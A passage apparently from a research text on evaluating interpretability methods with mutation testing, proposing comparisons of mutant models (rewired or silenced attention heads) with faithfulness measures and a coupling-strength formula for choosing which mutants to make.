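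The experimenters should also compare mutants with a measure that takes less work, as Just and colleagues did with statement coverage. Faithfulness on the unaltered models is the obvious choice. If it predicts how methods rank on real cases as well as mutants do, there is little reason to make mutants for comparing methods.

The same data would show which mutants are worth making. The formula for coupling strength also works if t is a method instead of a test input. Then m(t) is the share of runs in which the method detects the mutant, and f(t) is the share in which it gets the real case right. Testers should leave out real cases that every method gets right, since every mutant would have a coupling strength of 1 with them. If rewired heads were strongly coupled to the remaining real cases and silenced heads were not, testers could stop silencing heads and use the computing time to rewire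 them.
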